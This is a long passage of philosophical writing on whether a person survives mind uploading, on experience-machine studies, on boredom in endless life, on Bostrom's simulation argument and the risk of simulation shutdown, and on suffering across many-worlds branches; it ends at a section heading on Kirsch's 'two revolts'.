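A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers asks us to imagine a twin whose brain matches his in every detail. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Similarity is not enough for survival, so functionalists who accept that uploads are conscious still need a reason to think that a person would survive uploading.

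The problem is clearest when there are two copies. Suppose a harmless scan of a man called Dave produces DigiDave, who lives in a computer, while BioDave gets up from the scanner and goes home. Chalmers builds the pessimist's argument from this case:

1. If the scan leaves Dave's body alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the body lives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the body.
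3. Therefore DigiDave is not Dave after a destructive scan, and Dave has died.

The first premise is hard to deny. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave as DigiDave does, and if both were Dave, they would be the same person, even while one was asleep and the other awake. Some philosophers deny the second premise because they think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, DigiDave would be Dave if BioDave had died, but not otherwise. This is odd, because whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on what happened to a body in another room.

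Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. It seems absurd that any one of these operations could kill him, and if none does, the fully artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. Chalmers then argues that if Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, minutes or even seconds. It is hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once, as in a destructive upload, would be different.

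One objection to the slow version is that survival comes in degrees. If each operation preserved 99 per cent of what made Dave the person he was the month before, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 months, and he would have partly died without anyone noticing. Chalmers replies that our brains also replace their matter over the years, and we don't think this kills us.

The fast version is easier to resist, because the stages in between may be what preserve identity. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one by one, most of us call the result the same ship, but a new ship built to the same plan is a different one. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that he would also survive a destructive scan, but would hesitate to have one.

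Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two procedures are equivalent with respect to identity. If so, gradual replacement, which Chalmers prefers, is no safer than scan-and-copy. But equivalence alone doesn't help the optimist, because someone who is sure that a destructive scan kills could conclude that slow replacement also kills, with no definite time of death.

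The New Atlantis reports that Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher and himself a transhumanist, also thinks uploading will not preserve identity. In his view, people who hope it will are treating the mind as separable from matter, which contradicts their own materialism. They can answer that nothing has to leave the body, just as a song can be copied from a tape to a disc without a soul passing between them.

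A song is a poor model for a person, though, because two discs can hold the same song, while BioDave and DigiDave are two people. Mark Walker accepts this in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. Philosophers call the song a type and each recording a token. Walker thinks uploading preserves the type but not the token, and that it may still be worthwhile. That depends on why someone wants to live. A scientist who mainly wants her life's work finished may be content if a copy finishes it, but someone who wants to keep having experiences gains nothing if a copy has them instead.

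The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) strongly influenced Chalmers's discussion, thought we are wrong to treat identity as what matters in survival. In one thought experiment he discusses, surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. You would surely have survived if only one operation had succeeded, and a second success can hardly make things worse. Yet you can't be identical to both patients, since they are two people. Parfit concluded that what matters is *relation R*, a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. You can have this relation to two people at once.

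On this view, there is no hidden fact about which Dave is the real one. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best answer to the case of two copies, though he notes that it leaves the awkward question of whether DigiDave has an equal right to Dave's possessions and friends.

| View | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival requires the living brain or body | Dave dies | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave |
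| Survival goes to the closest successor | Dave survives | Dave is DigiDave | Dave is BioDave |
| Parfit: relation R matters | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both |

Parfit's view is hardest to accept from BioDave's perspective. In one of Parfit's examples, a machine sends a replica of a man to Mars but damages the man's heart, so that he will die within days. Parfit thought the man's prospects were nearly as good as ordinary survival, but few dying people would be much comforted that their replica was well.

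Philosophers disagree about whether a person can survive being copied. Chalmers cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter, while 31 per cent thought it kills them. In the larger 2020 survey, 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent chose death. That survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which 28 per cent counted as survival and 54 per cent as death. Not everybody answered both questions, but the difference suggests that some pessimists about uploading have more doubts about surviving in a computer than about surviving as a copy.

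This uncertainty matters less to someone who is about to die. A dying patient loses at most a few days if a destructive scan is fatal, whereas a healthy person of 30 could lose half a century. The patient still has to consider the upload, who may be a new person with a bad life that the upload never agreed to.

### If nobody has a self to lose

Gray, Chalmers and most transhumanists assume that there is a self that might or might not survive uploading. Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, only the brain's model of one, and Ligotti agrees.

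If Metzinger is right that there is no self, uploading cannot leave one behind. The upload would run a self-model similar to BioDave's and feel sure that it was Dave. BioDave also feels sure of this when he wakes each morning, and he has no better reason to. The objection from identity therefore loses much of its force, because it depends on the assumption that ordinary survival preserves something extra that uploading destroys.

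If there are no selves, the promise of immortality is weakened just as much, because there is no self for technology to make last forever. An upload could offer at most more of the continuity that ordinary life already has. That gives people who are satisfied with such continuity some reason to want uploading, but neither uploading nor medicine can provide anything more. There would also be less reason to upload yourself in particular, since starting Vera, with her painless life, might do as much good as continuing Dave.

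The view still leaves death and suffering to worry about. Organisms die, and Metzinger's proposed ban shows how seriously he takes suffering. People who accept the view also react to it differently. Ligotti is horrified that there is no self. Parfit, who also denied that we have a separately existing self, wrote that he had once seemed to be moving through a glass tunnel towards darkness, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view. Afterwards he cared less about his own future and more about other people.

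Gray finds it ironic that transhumanists hope to escape accident and death as themselves, on terms they choose. The ancient mystics, he says, knew that they could escape only by giving up their individuality, and they worked hard to lose it. His criticism is fair to transhumanists who want a permanent self, but Parfit's view suits those who are happy to become somebody else gradually.

### Nozick's machine

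Suppose the upload is conscious and Dave has survived in every way that matters to him. He now lives in a virtual world, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a famous reason to think his life would be missing something. In the 1989 version of his thought experiment, reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you. You plug in for life and forget that you did. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside.

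Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He was arguing against the view that only how our experiences feel can make our lives go better or worse for us. If that view were true, refusing would be a mistake. According to *Experience Machine* (2016), Nozick also concluded that well-being includes something like an ability to connect with reality.

Experiments have since made the refusals harder to interpret. Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling people that they had lived inside a machine so far and asking whether they wanted to leave. He told one group nothing about their real lives outside the machine, another that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were rich artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), tried to design a less biased case by asking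 what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill.

| Study | Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in, using Nozick's original version | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill | 47% |
| De Brigard | Leave for an unknown life | 54% |
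| De Brigard | Leave for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Choose for the stranger | 45% |

De Brigard's usual explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this explanation look stronger than it is by presenting the 13 per cent as his general result. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, that figure came only from the prison group, and plenty of people would stay in a pleasant illusion to avoid prison. The other two groups are more informative. About half of their members would leave everything they knew for reality, and about half would turn down both reality and a fortune. Staying may not be a bias, since people who have spent their lives in a machine would have friends and plans there.

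Weijers also found that about a third of the people who refused to plug in ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break. In Guido Löhr's study, 46 per cent of the philosophers who preferred reality made mistakes of this kind or imagined things that weren't in the story, compared with 39 per cent of non-philosophers. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 77 per cent said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would.

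In a 2017 reply to De Brigard and Weijers, Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, one real and one in a machine. More than 90 per cent preferred the real one, though the figure may be inflated because they could not answer that the lives were equally good. Together, the studies suggest that most people give reality some weight, but that pleasure, familiarity and the fear of malfunction often outweigh it.

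Even a decisive argument against Nozick's machine would apply to only one version of the transhumanist hope. A person in the machine forgets the outside world, believes false companions are real and receives experiences chosen in advance. An upload could remember everything, spend its time with other uploads and fail at things it tried to do. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, points to people who already find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online world that its users know to be virtual.

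### Are virtual things real?

Chalmers goes further in *Reality+* (2022), where he argues that virtual worlds are real. A virtual tree is a pattern of data inside a computer, which exists, affects other patterns and the people who encounter it, and remains when nobody is looking. Someone who knows that the tree is virtual is under no illusion. Chalmers concludes that life in a virtual world can be about as meaningful as life outside one, because people there can make real choices and have real friends.

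*The Virtual Isn't Real* (2024) argues for a strict division between the virtual and the real. A hologram of a tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger, and every virtual thing is an artefact that depends on ordinary matter. A headset can fool the eyes and hands, but it cannot feed the person wearing it. Ordinary reality is whatever will remain when the machines fail, as all machines eventually do.

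Chalmers can accept the point about tigers. His distinction between rain and computers helps sort out what a virtual world can contain. A virtual meal nourishes nobody, but a virtual chess game is a game of chess, and a promise made in a virtual room is as binding as any other. Much of what people value most, such as friendship, argument, music and mathematics, seems to be like chess in this respect. Food matters less to an upload, which needs electricity instead. Dependence on machines makes a virtual life fragile, but no more unreal than a city that depends on farms.

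A person who loves wild places would lose more. A virtual forest can be beautiful and surprising, but nothing in it has lived for millions of years without us. Gray also thinks that the virtual worlds people design for themselves might collide. He jokes that the few who have escaped their ageing bodies could be stuck beside an immortal Donald Trump at a never-ending Mar-a-Lago. The obvious way to avoid unwanted neighbours is to live alone among simulated ones, but that raises Nozick's worry again.

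### Nothing that needs doing

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do all day if technology had solved every practical problem. Machines would do all the jobs, but he thinks the difficulty extends well beyond jobs. Almost anything we do as a means to an end would become pointless, because there would be an easier way to achieve that end. People exercise partly to stay healthy, but a pill could keep them healthy. They study to learn things, but a change to the brain could put the knowledge there directly. A machine might even look after children better than their parents could.

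Bostrom replies that people could still feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences and do some things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. Some purposes, such as keeping a promise or honouring a tradition, might also survive because they depend on a particular person's effort.

These defences work well enough for a life of leisure, which many people already enjoy, but they are less convincing for anyone who wants to be needed. Zapffe would have called most of the list distraction. Uploading also weakens the last defence, since a friend who wants Dave's company in particular could have a copy of Dave. But someone who is ill or poor today would be right to find this an enviable problem, and losing a purpose such as fighting cancer is a very small loss compared with the benefit of ending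 cancer.

### Would forever be too long?

An upload might have far more time to fill than people do now. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen to someone of her character has already happened to her. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and refuses to drink the elixir again.

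Williams did not think life was bad in general. He thought people have reason to go on living as long as they have *categorical desires*, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. These desires are not conditional on being alive, so they can give people a reason to stay alive. He argued that if Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust the desires that come with it. If it changes enough to give her new ones, the future life may no longer have anything to do with what she wants now.

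John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures do not run out. If you climb a mountain just to prove that you can, you don't need to do it again, but people return to good food, sex, music and prayer all their lives, and a sensible mixture of these might stay satisfying indefinitely. He also denied that a changing character is a special problem for immortals. A ten-year-old wants almost nothing that she will want at fifty, but she still has reason to grow up. Chalmers similarly thinks that a person could survive a complete redesign of their mind if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before.

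Fischer's reply is strong against the claim that every endless life must be tedious, but it is weaker over enormous spans of time, because nobody knows whether a taste for music could survive a billion years. There also remains Vinge's doubt about whether a constantly growing mind would keep any fellow-feeling with its original self. Parfit's relation R comes in degrees, so a person who changes slowly forever may be connected to their self a century later but have almost nothing in common with their self a million years later.

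Unlike Elina, uploads could erase their memory of a favourite novel and read it again, or remove their capacity for boredom. But Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life, and uploads could remove the feeling without improving the life. Someone who counted the same hundred blades of grass forever with perfect delight would never be bored. If only feelings matter, nothing is wrong with that life, yet few of us would want it.

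Even if Williams is right about eternity, his argument also gives no reason to prefer 80 good years to 800. In the 2020 survey, 45 per cent of the philosophers who answered would choose immortality and 41 per cent would not, but many of those who would not might still accept a few extra centuries.

Elina had a great advantage over an upload because she could choose to stop living. An upload that grew tired of life could ask to be switched off, but whoever controlled the computer could refuse or restart it from a backup. Gray recalls that the gods in some Greek myths regarded immortality as a curse. Before agreeing to a scan, Dave should find out who could end his uploaded life and whether he could end it himself.

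## What follows for the singularity if we may live in a simulation?

An uploaded person would depend on whoever ran the computer. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that we may depend on somebody in the same way without knowing it. He did not claim to have shown that we do, only that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level reaches a posthuman stage.
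2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs many *ancestor simulations*, detailed computer simulations of people like its own forebears.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, so we almost certainly do too.

Bostrom defines a posthuman civilisation as one with most of the technologies that physics allows. His simulation argument works equally well whether reaching that stage takes decades or hundreds of thousands of years.

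### Counting simulated people

Suppose that H people live in an average civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage and run ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number that each of these runs. For every original history there are then, on average, pN simulated histories with H people in each. The simulated share of all these people is

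f = pNH ÷ (pNH + H) = pN ÷ (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations and each runs a million, pN is 1,000 and f is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.999.

| p, if N is 1,000,000 | pN | Simulated share, f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Bostrom thinks N would be so large that f could stay low only if p were almost zero, which requires one of the first two alternatives to be true. He estimates that a brain carries out between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. For 100 billion people living 50 years each, this comes to between about 10^34 and 10^37 operations, roughly ten times the total he gives. The slip hardly matters, because he cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. At that speed, it could simulate the whole mental history of humanity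 in at most about 15 millionths of a second. The simulators could save computation on everything else by leaving out the inside of the Earth and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looked through a microscope.

### Where critics resist

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Pearce and biological theorists of consciousness reject this, so the argument gives them no reason to think they are simulated. However, according to Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument*, a list of contributions to the debate, the philosopher Barry Dainton argues that we might be living simulated lives even if computers cannot be conscious. For example, a machine could feed false experiences to living brains.

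The formula also assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people beforehand as civilisations that never do. If the ones that never run simulations have a million times as many people, then with p at one in a thousand and N at a million, f drops from 0.999 to 0.001. The argument therefore needs an extra assumption, though a fairly easy one to make, that no such enormous difference exists. In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki acknowledged a bug in the original argument and offered two repairs.

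To get from f to a belief about ourselves, Bostrom needs a *bland indifference principle*. If a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, you should be x confident that you live in one. Similarly, he argues, if 60 per cent of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, and you have never been tested for it, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it, however different you are from everyone else.

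The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepted that simulated people probably far outnumber the rest and rejected only this last step. He examined four readings of the principle and found that none of them justified the step. Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misread the principle. The DNA example makes the principle hard to resist for anyone who has no relevant evidence, but people can disagree about whether they have any. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that world-famous people might have an additional reason to suspect they are in a simulation, since simulators might take more interest in them.

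Lyle Crawford worried that the same kind of counting leads to a conclusion that seems absurd. On some theories of the universe, random fluctuations will eventually produce conscious brains with false memories, in far greater numbers than evolution or simulators ever could. We should then conclude that we are such brains. Bostrom blames those theories rather than the counting, and reports that most cosmologists now do too.

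Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. Our evidence about what computers can do comes from the world we observe, and if that world is a simulation, the evidence may not apply to the computers outside it. Bostrom answers that if we live in a simulation, the third alternative is true anyway, and if we don't, our evidence is sound and the argument holds. The first half of this reply doesn't quite follow, because we might be among a handful of simulated people in a universe where almost nobody else is simulated. But anyone who objects on those grounds has already conceded that we live in a simulation.

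The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that simulating our universe would take an impossible amount of energy. Bostrom replies that Vazza assumes a complete simulation, whereas simulators need only fool the people inside. The planet-sized computer still exists only as a calculation, and nobody has simulated a human mind. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly equally among the three alternatives. He now gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number.

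### What singularitarians would have to accept

In his 2001 draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom took aim more openly at his own movement. He called the belief that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor simulations a "transhumanist dogma", and said it was false unless we are in a simulation now. Kurzweil, for example, expects intelligence to spread through the universe and turn much of its matter into computers. If civilisations commonly do this and use even a tiny part of their computing power to simulate their past, p and N are both large, and Kurzweil should conclude that he is probably in a simulation.

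A singularitarian can avoid this conclusion by denying that posthumans would want to run such simulations. Bostrom admits that posthumans might learn nothing from them, and might find it more efficient to entertain themselves by directly stimulating their brains' reward centres. But Kurzweil's posthumans are people who have merged with their machines and kept many of their human interests. The more human posthumans remain, the less plausible it is that almost none of them would care about their own history.

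Elon Musk accepted the third alternative, that we live in a simulation. According to Motherboard, he put the chance that we live in "base reality", one that nobody is simulating, at one in billions, and said we should hope he was right, because otherwise civilisation would end. He overlooked the second alternative, in which posthumans survive but don't run such simulations.

We cannot tell from the simulation argument whether an intelligence explosion will happen, since machines could design better machines inside a simulation or outside one. But in a simulation, every calculation would use computing power that belongs to the people outside. Bostrom suggests that they might limit how much of it a simulated civilisation can use, or end that civilisation when its demands become excessive, so that most simulated civilisations never run simulations of their own. The outsiders' computing power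 would then be another ceiling besides those that Ord lists, and no research inside the simulation could raise it.

### A bleak reading of each alternative

The first alternative is grim, though it doesn't mean that we will die out soon. Bostrom notes that humanity could stay near its present level for a very long time, or fall back to a primitive one and remain there. The alternative is also much gloomier than what most outcome pessimists claim. Extinction would rule out the third alternative only if it were nearly universal. If half of all civilisations destroyed themselves and the other half ran a million simulations each, f would still be 0.999998. Even if 999 in every thousand failed, the result would be the one worked out above.

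The kind of extinction Yudkowsky and Soares describe might not let us avoid the conclusion that we probably live in a simulation. In their story people die but the superintelligence survives, with more computing power than people ever had. If it wanted to know how species like ours behave, perhaps because it expected to meet others, it could simulate human history many times. Bostrom's first alternative would then have to mean that the machines die out too.

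The second alternative could be good news. Motherboard prefers it to the other two and suggests that posthumans might think it wrong to create people in a world as sad as ours. Benatar would agree, since each simulation would create about 100 billion people and harm nearly all of them by doing so. Anyone who shares Metzinger's fear of an explosion of artificial suffering would agree too. Bostrom is less sure. He points out that we tend to see the existence of the human race as having great value, and that moral agreement would not be enough without effective laws. If a thousand civilisations condemned ancestor simulations but one failed to stop an enthusiast from running a million, simulated people would outnumber unsimulated people by a thousand to one.

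Under the third alternative, somebody chose to make a world containing smallpox and the slave trade. Pearce called the simulation argument perhaps the first interesting argument for a Creator in 2,000 years, which Bostrom lists as an exaggerated compliment. Theologians have long struggled with the *problem of evil*, the question of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow so much suffering. The question is different for simulators because nobody has to assume they are good. Motherboard concludes from the state of the world that they are far from perfectly moral.

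The simulators might have reasons we can't see, as theists often say of God. For example, a historian studying the causes of the First World War would have to simulate the trenches. But Bostrom also imagines simulators who can edit people's brains and rerun the last few seconds whenever something goes wrong. Simulators with that much control who leave a child in agony to get accurate data are experimenting on someone who never agreed to it, which would be wrong under Shiffrin's principle.

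Dainton has tried to use the idea of simulators to defend belief in God. Theists often explain murder and war by saying that God gave people free will, but this does not explain earthquakes or malaria. If we live in a simulation, the free beings who made it may have chosen to include earthquakes and malaria, and the world that God made may contain no natural evils. Dustin Crummett has defended this solution. However, it still means that God allows a few programmers to torment billions of people, and it does not help theists if our world is not a simulation.

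Bostrom mentions another solution, which he calls farfetched. Simulators could skip the painful parts of our lives and give us false memories of them, so that nobody has ever really suffered. He adds that you can take this idea seriously only when you are not suffering.

Philosophical pessimists don't need a creator to blame for suffering. If virtual things are real, as Chalmers argues, then virtual pain is real too, and a life is just as good or bad for the person living it whether or not it runs on a computer. The number of simulations should trouble pessimists more. If p is one in a thousand and N is a million, there would be about a thousand simulated histories for each original, with the same plagues and happy childhoods. Anyone who thinks the suffering in history outweighs the happiness would have to conclude that the simulations make the total about a thousand times worse.

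### Would the simulators switch us off?

A simulated civilisation that builds its own ancestor simulations uses more of its simulators' computing power. Bostrom noted in 2003 that if simulating even one posthuman civilisation would take too much computing power, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. Peter Jenkins thought simulators would stop each run when the technology to create simulations became widespread inside it. He estimated that this would happen around 2050, only five years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity, and concluded that planning beyond then was futile. Even someone who thought Jenkins was probably right would have good reason to keep paying into a pension, since they would need the money if the world continued and would lose little by saving it otherwise.

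Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, makes the most careful case that, if we live in a simulation, creating our own could lead the simulators to shut ours down. If simulations can contain simulations without limit, the program never finishes, and the simplest remedy is to end any simulation that starts its own. The simulators could instead change the laws of physics inside that simulation, or the wishes of its people, but it would then no longer be useful for studying what might have happened in their own past.

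Greene illustrates the choice with a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that runs millions of simulations of her own past life. It shuts down any simulation in which the simulated Margaret starts the program herself. Greene sets the value of running it at +1 if she is the original Margaret and −1 if she is a simulation, because she will then cease to exist. Not running it is worth 0 either way. If q is her probability of being a simulation, given that she runs it, her expected value is

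(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

The original Margaret has the same reasons as her copies, so if this Margaret decides to run the program, the original probably did too. There are then millions of simulated Margarets and only one original, which makes q almost 1 and the expected value almost −1, so she should not run it. If she expects not to run it for reasons that the original shares, she can infer that she is probably the original.

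This reasoning treats her choice as evidence about her situation. Causal decision theorists think that she should consider only what her choice would bring about. For some of them the case has no stable answer, because running the program looks more dangerous as she becomes more certain that she will run it, and safer as she becomes more certain that she won't.

Greene thinks civilisations are in much the same position. Scientists would not have switched on the Large Hadron Collider if they had found even a small chance, such as one in 100,000, that it would destroy the world. If advanced civilisations are equally careful about ancestor simulations, hardly any will run them and we are probably not in one. The danger would be a reason to believe the second alternative.

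Bostrom replies that the caution would have to be almost universal. Greene partly anticipates this, arguing that a civilisation unable to restrain its reckless members would destroy itself with some other technology first. But self-replicating nanobots would kill a reckless civilisation whether or not it was simulated, whereas ancestor simulations endanger only simulated civilisations. Reckless people in the original world could run as many as they liked without harm, and their simulations are the ones that matter to the simulation argument.

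The simulators may also not want to end the simulation. If they suspect that they are simulated themselves, they may most want to watch the moment when a society builds its first simulations. They could slow the program down or cap its use of resources instead. Bostrom adds that the people in a simulation could continue elsewhere after it ends. Greene fairly compares counting on this to relying on speculative theology, but his own account of what the simulators want is also a guess.

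Greene gives a similar warning about experiments to find out whether we are simulated. In a paper circulated in 2012, the physicist Silas Beane and two colleagues proposed looking for signs of a computer's grid in the pattern of high-energy cosmic rays. Greene argues that if people discovered they were simulated, their history would diverge from that of the original world, and the simulators might lose interest. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a test that would work, but he doubts that we could design one, since the simulators could fake the readings. The discovery might not change history much, since many people already believe that somebody made the world and still lead ordinary lives.

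In *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, Torres (2014) considers simulators who do allow simulations within simulations. Our simulators would then probably have simulators of their own, and so on upwards. If any of these worlds ended, every world below it would end too. Since each world can contain several others, most people would live near the bottom. Motherboard makes the same argument with numbers. If each of ten levels has ten ways to destroy everything below it, the lowest level can be destroyed from above in 90 ways. With 1,000 levels, the number is 9,990.

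The number of ways to die matters less than their probability. If each higher level has a 1 per cent chance of failing during our lifetimes, nine levels give a total risk of about 9 per cent, while 999 make disaster almost certain. But on Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could run all of human history in a tiny fraction of a second, so a war or accident in the world outside would have very little time to interrupt it. The dangers Torres and Jenkins describe also largely exclude each other. If simulators shut down any world that starts running its own simulations, a tall stack of worlds with us at the bottom cannot form.

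### Older false worlds

People suspected that the world was fake long before computers existed. The Gnostics, religious groups that competed with the early Christians, believed that an inferior god, the demiurge, had made the material world. In *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015), Gray argues that their religion survives among people who consider themselves scientific. He told VICE that its two main ideas were that humans are spirits trapped in flesh and that a special kind of knowledge can free them. He regards Kurzweil's hope of uploading as a modern version of Gnosticism. In a passage quoted in Law & Liberty's *Is It All an Illusion?*, he makes the much broader claim that "Gnosticism has conquered the world".

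The simulators resemble the Gnostic demiurge, whom Gray describes, according to the Kirkus review of *The Soul of the Marionette*, as "at best a blunderer". Gnostics believe that learning the truth about the world is the way out of it, but Bostrom promises no such escape, since someone who learned that they were simulated would still be in the simulation. He thinks ordinary science would remain the best guide to our surroundings, and he advises people who may be simulated to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind. Gray is also describing a wish, while Bostrom is making an argument that depends on numbers that could turn out to be wrong.

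Gray's comparison only partly fits uploading, because the Gnostics wanted to leave a world that somebody had made, while an upload would move into one. He makes a better point about the makers in a prediction quoted by Books & Culture, that the first thinking machines will be the work of "flawed, intermittently lucid animals". If we ever run ancestor simulations, we will be the blundering gods who made them. In *The Soul of the Marionette*, a 2023 review, Morgan accuses Gray of attacking a straw man by dwelling on failed utopias and ignoring the laws and technologies that have worked. That objection holds for people who want a malaria vaccine and have no desire to escape from matter.

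The Polish writer Stanisław Lem described artificial worlds in technical terms in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He used the word *phantomatics* for a technology that feeds artificial signals to a person's senses and changes them in response to what the person does. This feedback distinguishes it from film. Paziński's *Lematrix* quotes Lem as saying that someone connected to such a machine could experience "everything," such as climbing the Alps or walking on the Moon without a spacesuit. Livingston (1996), in *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, looked back to Lem when journalists and academics were presenting virtual reality as the start of a new era.

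Lem saw that a person might be unable to tell whether the session had ended, because getting up from the machine and going home could be part of the programme. This reason for doubt differs from Bostrom's. Lem's customer has a living brain and an ordinary life outside, so the case does not require conscious computers, and Lem does not estimate how many people are in such machines. He came closer to Bostrom in a story from the early 1960s, in which a Professor Corcoran keeps electronic minds in boxes and feeds them an imaginary world from recordings. Corcoran suspects he is in a box in somebody else's laboratory.

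The French theorist Jean Baudrillard used "simulation" for something that requires no computer. In *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981), he argued that images had once reflected reality, then distorted it, then concealed its absence, and finally lost any connection with it. He called the result *hyperreality*. One of his examples was Disneyland, which he thought exists as an obvious fantasy so that people will believe the rest of America is real. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), where machines keep people in a virtual world, the hero hides computer disks in a hollowed-out copy of the book. Baudrillard complained that the film-makers had misunderstood him, because they kept a clear line between the false world and the real one.

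Bostrom also distinguishes the real from the simulated. In his account, either we are in a computer simulation or we are not, and there is probably an original world that is not simulated. Baudrillard was describing a society that has stopped caring about the difference between a thing and its image. His claim could be true of people in the original world and false of people in a simulation who are attentive to their surroundings, so evidence for either view is not evidence for the other.

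### Suffering in other branches

Some physicists believe in other worlds that are not simulations. Hugh Everett's version of quantum mechanics, often called the many-worlds interpretation, describes the whole universe with a single wavefunction. *Is the Problem of Evil Made Worse by the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2022) explains that this wavefunction branches into multiple worlds when objects become entangled with their environment. All the branches are equally real, but in practice people in one branch cannot affect the others.

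In BLTC's 2008 essay *Quantum Ethics?*, Pearce draws the depressing conclusion for his own programme that even if our descendants end suffering everywhere they can reach, it will go on in other branches of the quantum multiverse. In some of them, no meteorite killed the dinosaurs, and no animal ever became able to edit its own genes. Pearce thinks this is true of most branches that contain life, and that nobody can send help. He adds that other universes may also lie beyond our reach, and that if past and future are equally real, nobody can undo past suffering either.

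His conclusion follows if the branches exist, but he admits that many physicists reject Everett's view or suspend judgement on it. His claim about most branches is a guess based on one planet, where a species able to do science did evolve. His point about the past is much more secure, and it suggests that his other claims need not stop us from acting. Doctors cannot help the victims of the Black Death, but that is no reason to withhold antibiotics from someone who is ill now.

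Pruss (2021), a philosopher, thinks many worlds would do more damage than that, because it would destroy the half of ethics that concerns consequences. If every possible outcome happens somewhere, reality as a whole contains the same suffering whatever we do, and preventing an evil only changes which branch we find ourselves in. Everett's defenders can answer that branches have different weights, which match the ordinary probabilities of quantum mechanics. If a careful driver has a one in a million chance of hitting a child and a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance, the branches where the drunk driver hits a child have a thousand times the weight. Whether a branch's weight should matter morally is disputed, but if it does, our choices matter as much as before.

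Pearce seems to accept the weights but thinks we should drive "ultracautiously", because even an unlikely accident happens in some branches. Vinding argues in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* that this doesn't follow. Someone who wants to reduce suffering should reduce the expected amount, whether there is one world or many. A one-in-a-million chance of an accident counts the same as an accident in branches with a millionth of the total weight. Extreme caution can also do harm, as when an ambulance arrives too late. People may well take too many risks on the road, but that would be true even if there were only one world.

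The branches are a problem for antinatalists too. If everyone on Earth followed Zapffe's last Messiah and stopped having children, human extinction would be as local as Pearce's paradise. Pearce advises ending suffering where we can, then using superintelligence to make life as good as possible in the part of the cosmos we can reach. He thinks perhaps we should forget that the rest exists once we are absolutely sure that nothing more can be done for it.

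## Do transhumanists and those who welcome extinction judge human life alike?

Pearce hopes for descendants much happier than we are, while Zapffe's last Messiah wants us to have no descendants. Either way, there would eventually be nobody like us. The American poet and critic Adam Kirsch thinks this likeness matters more than most people realise. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) he argues that radical environmentalists and transhumanists both expect the end of humanity as we know it, and that neither group would mourn it.

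### Kirsch's two revolts

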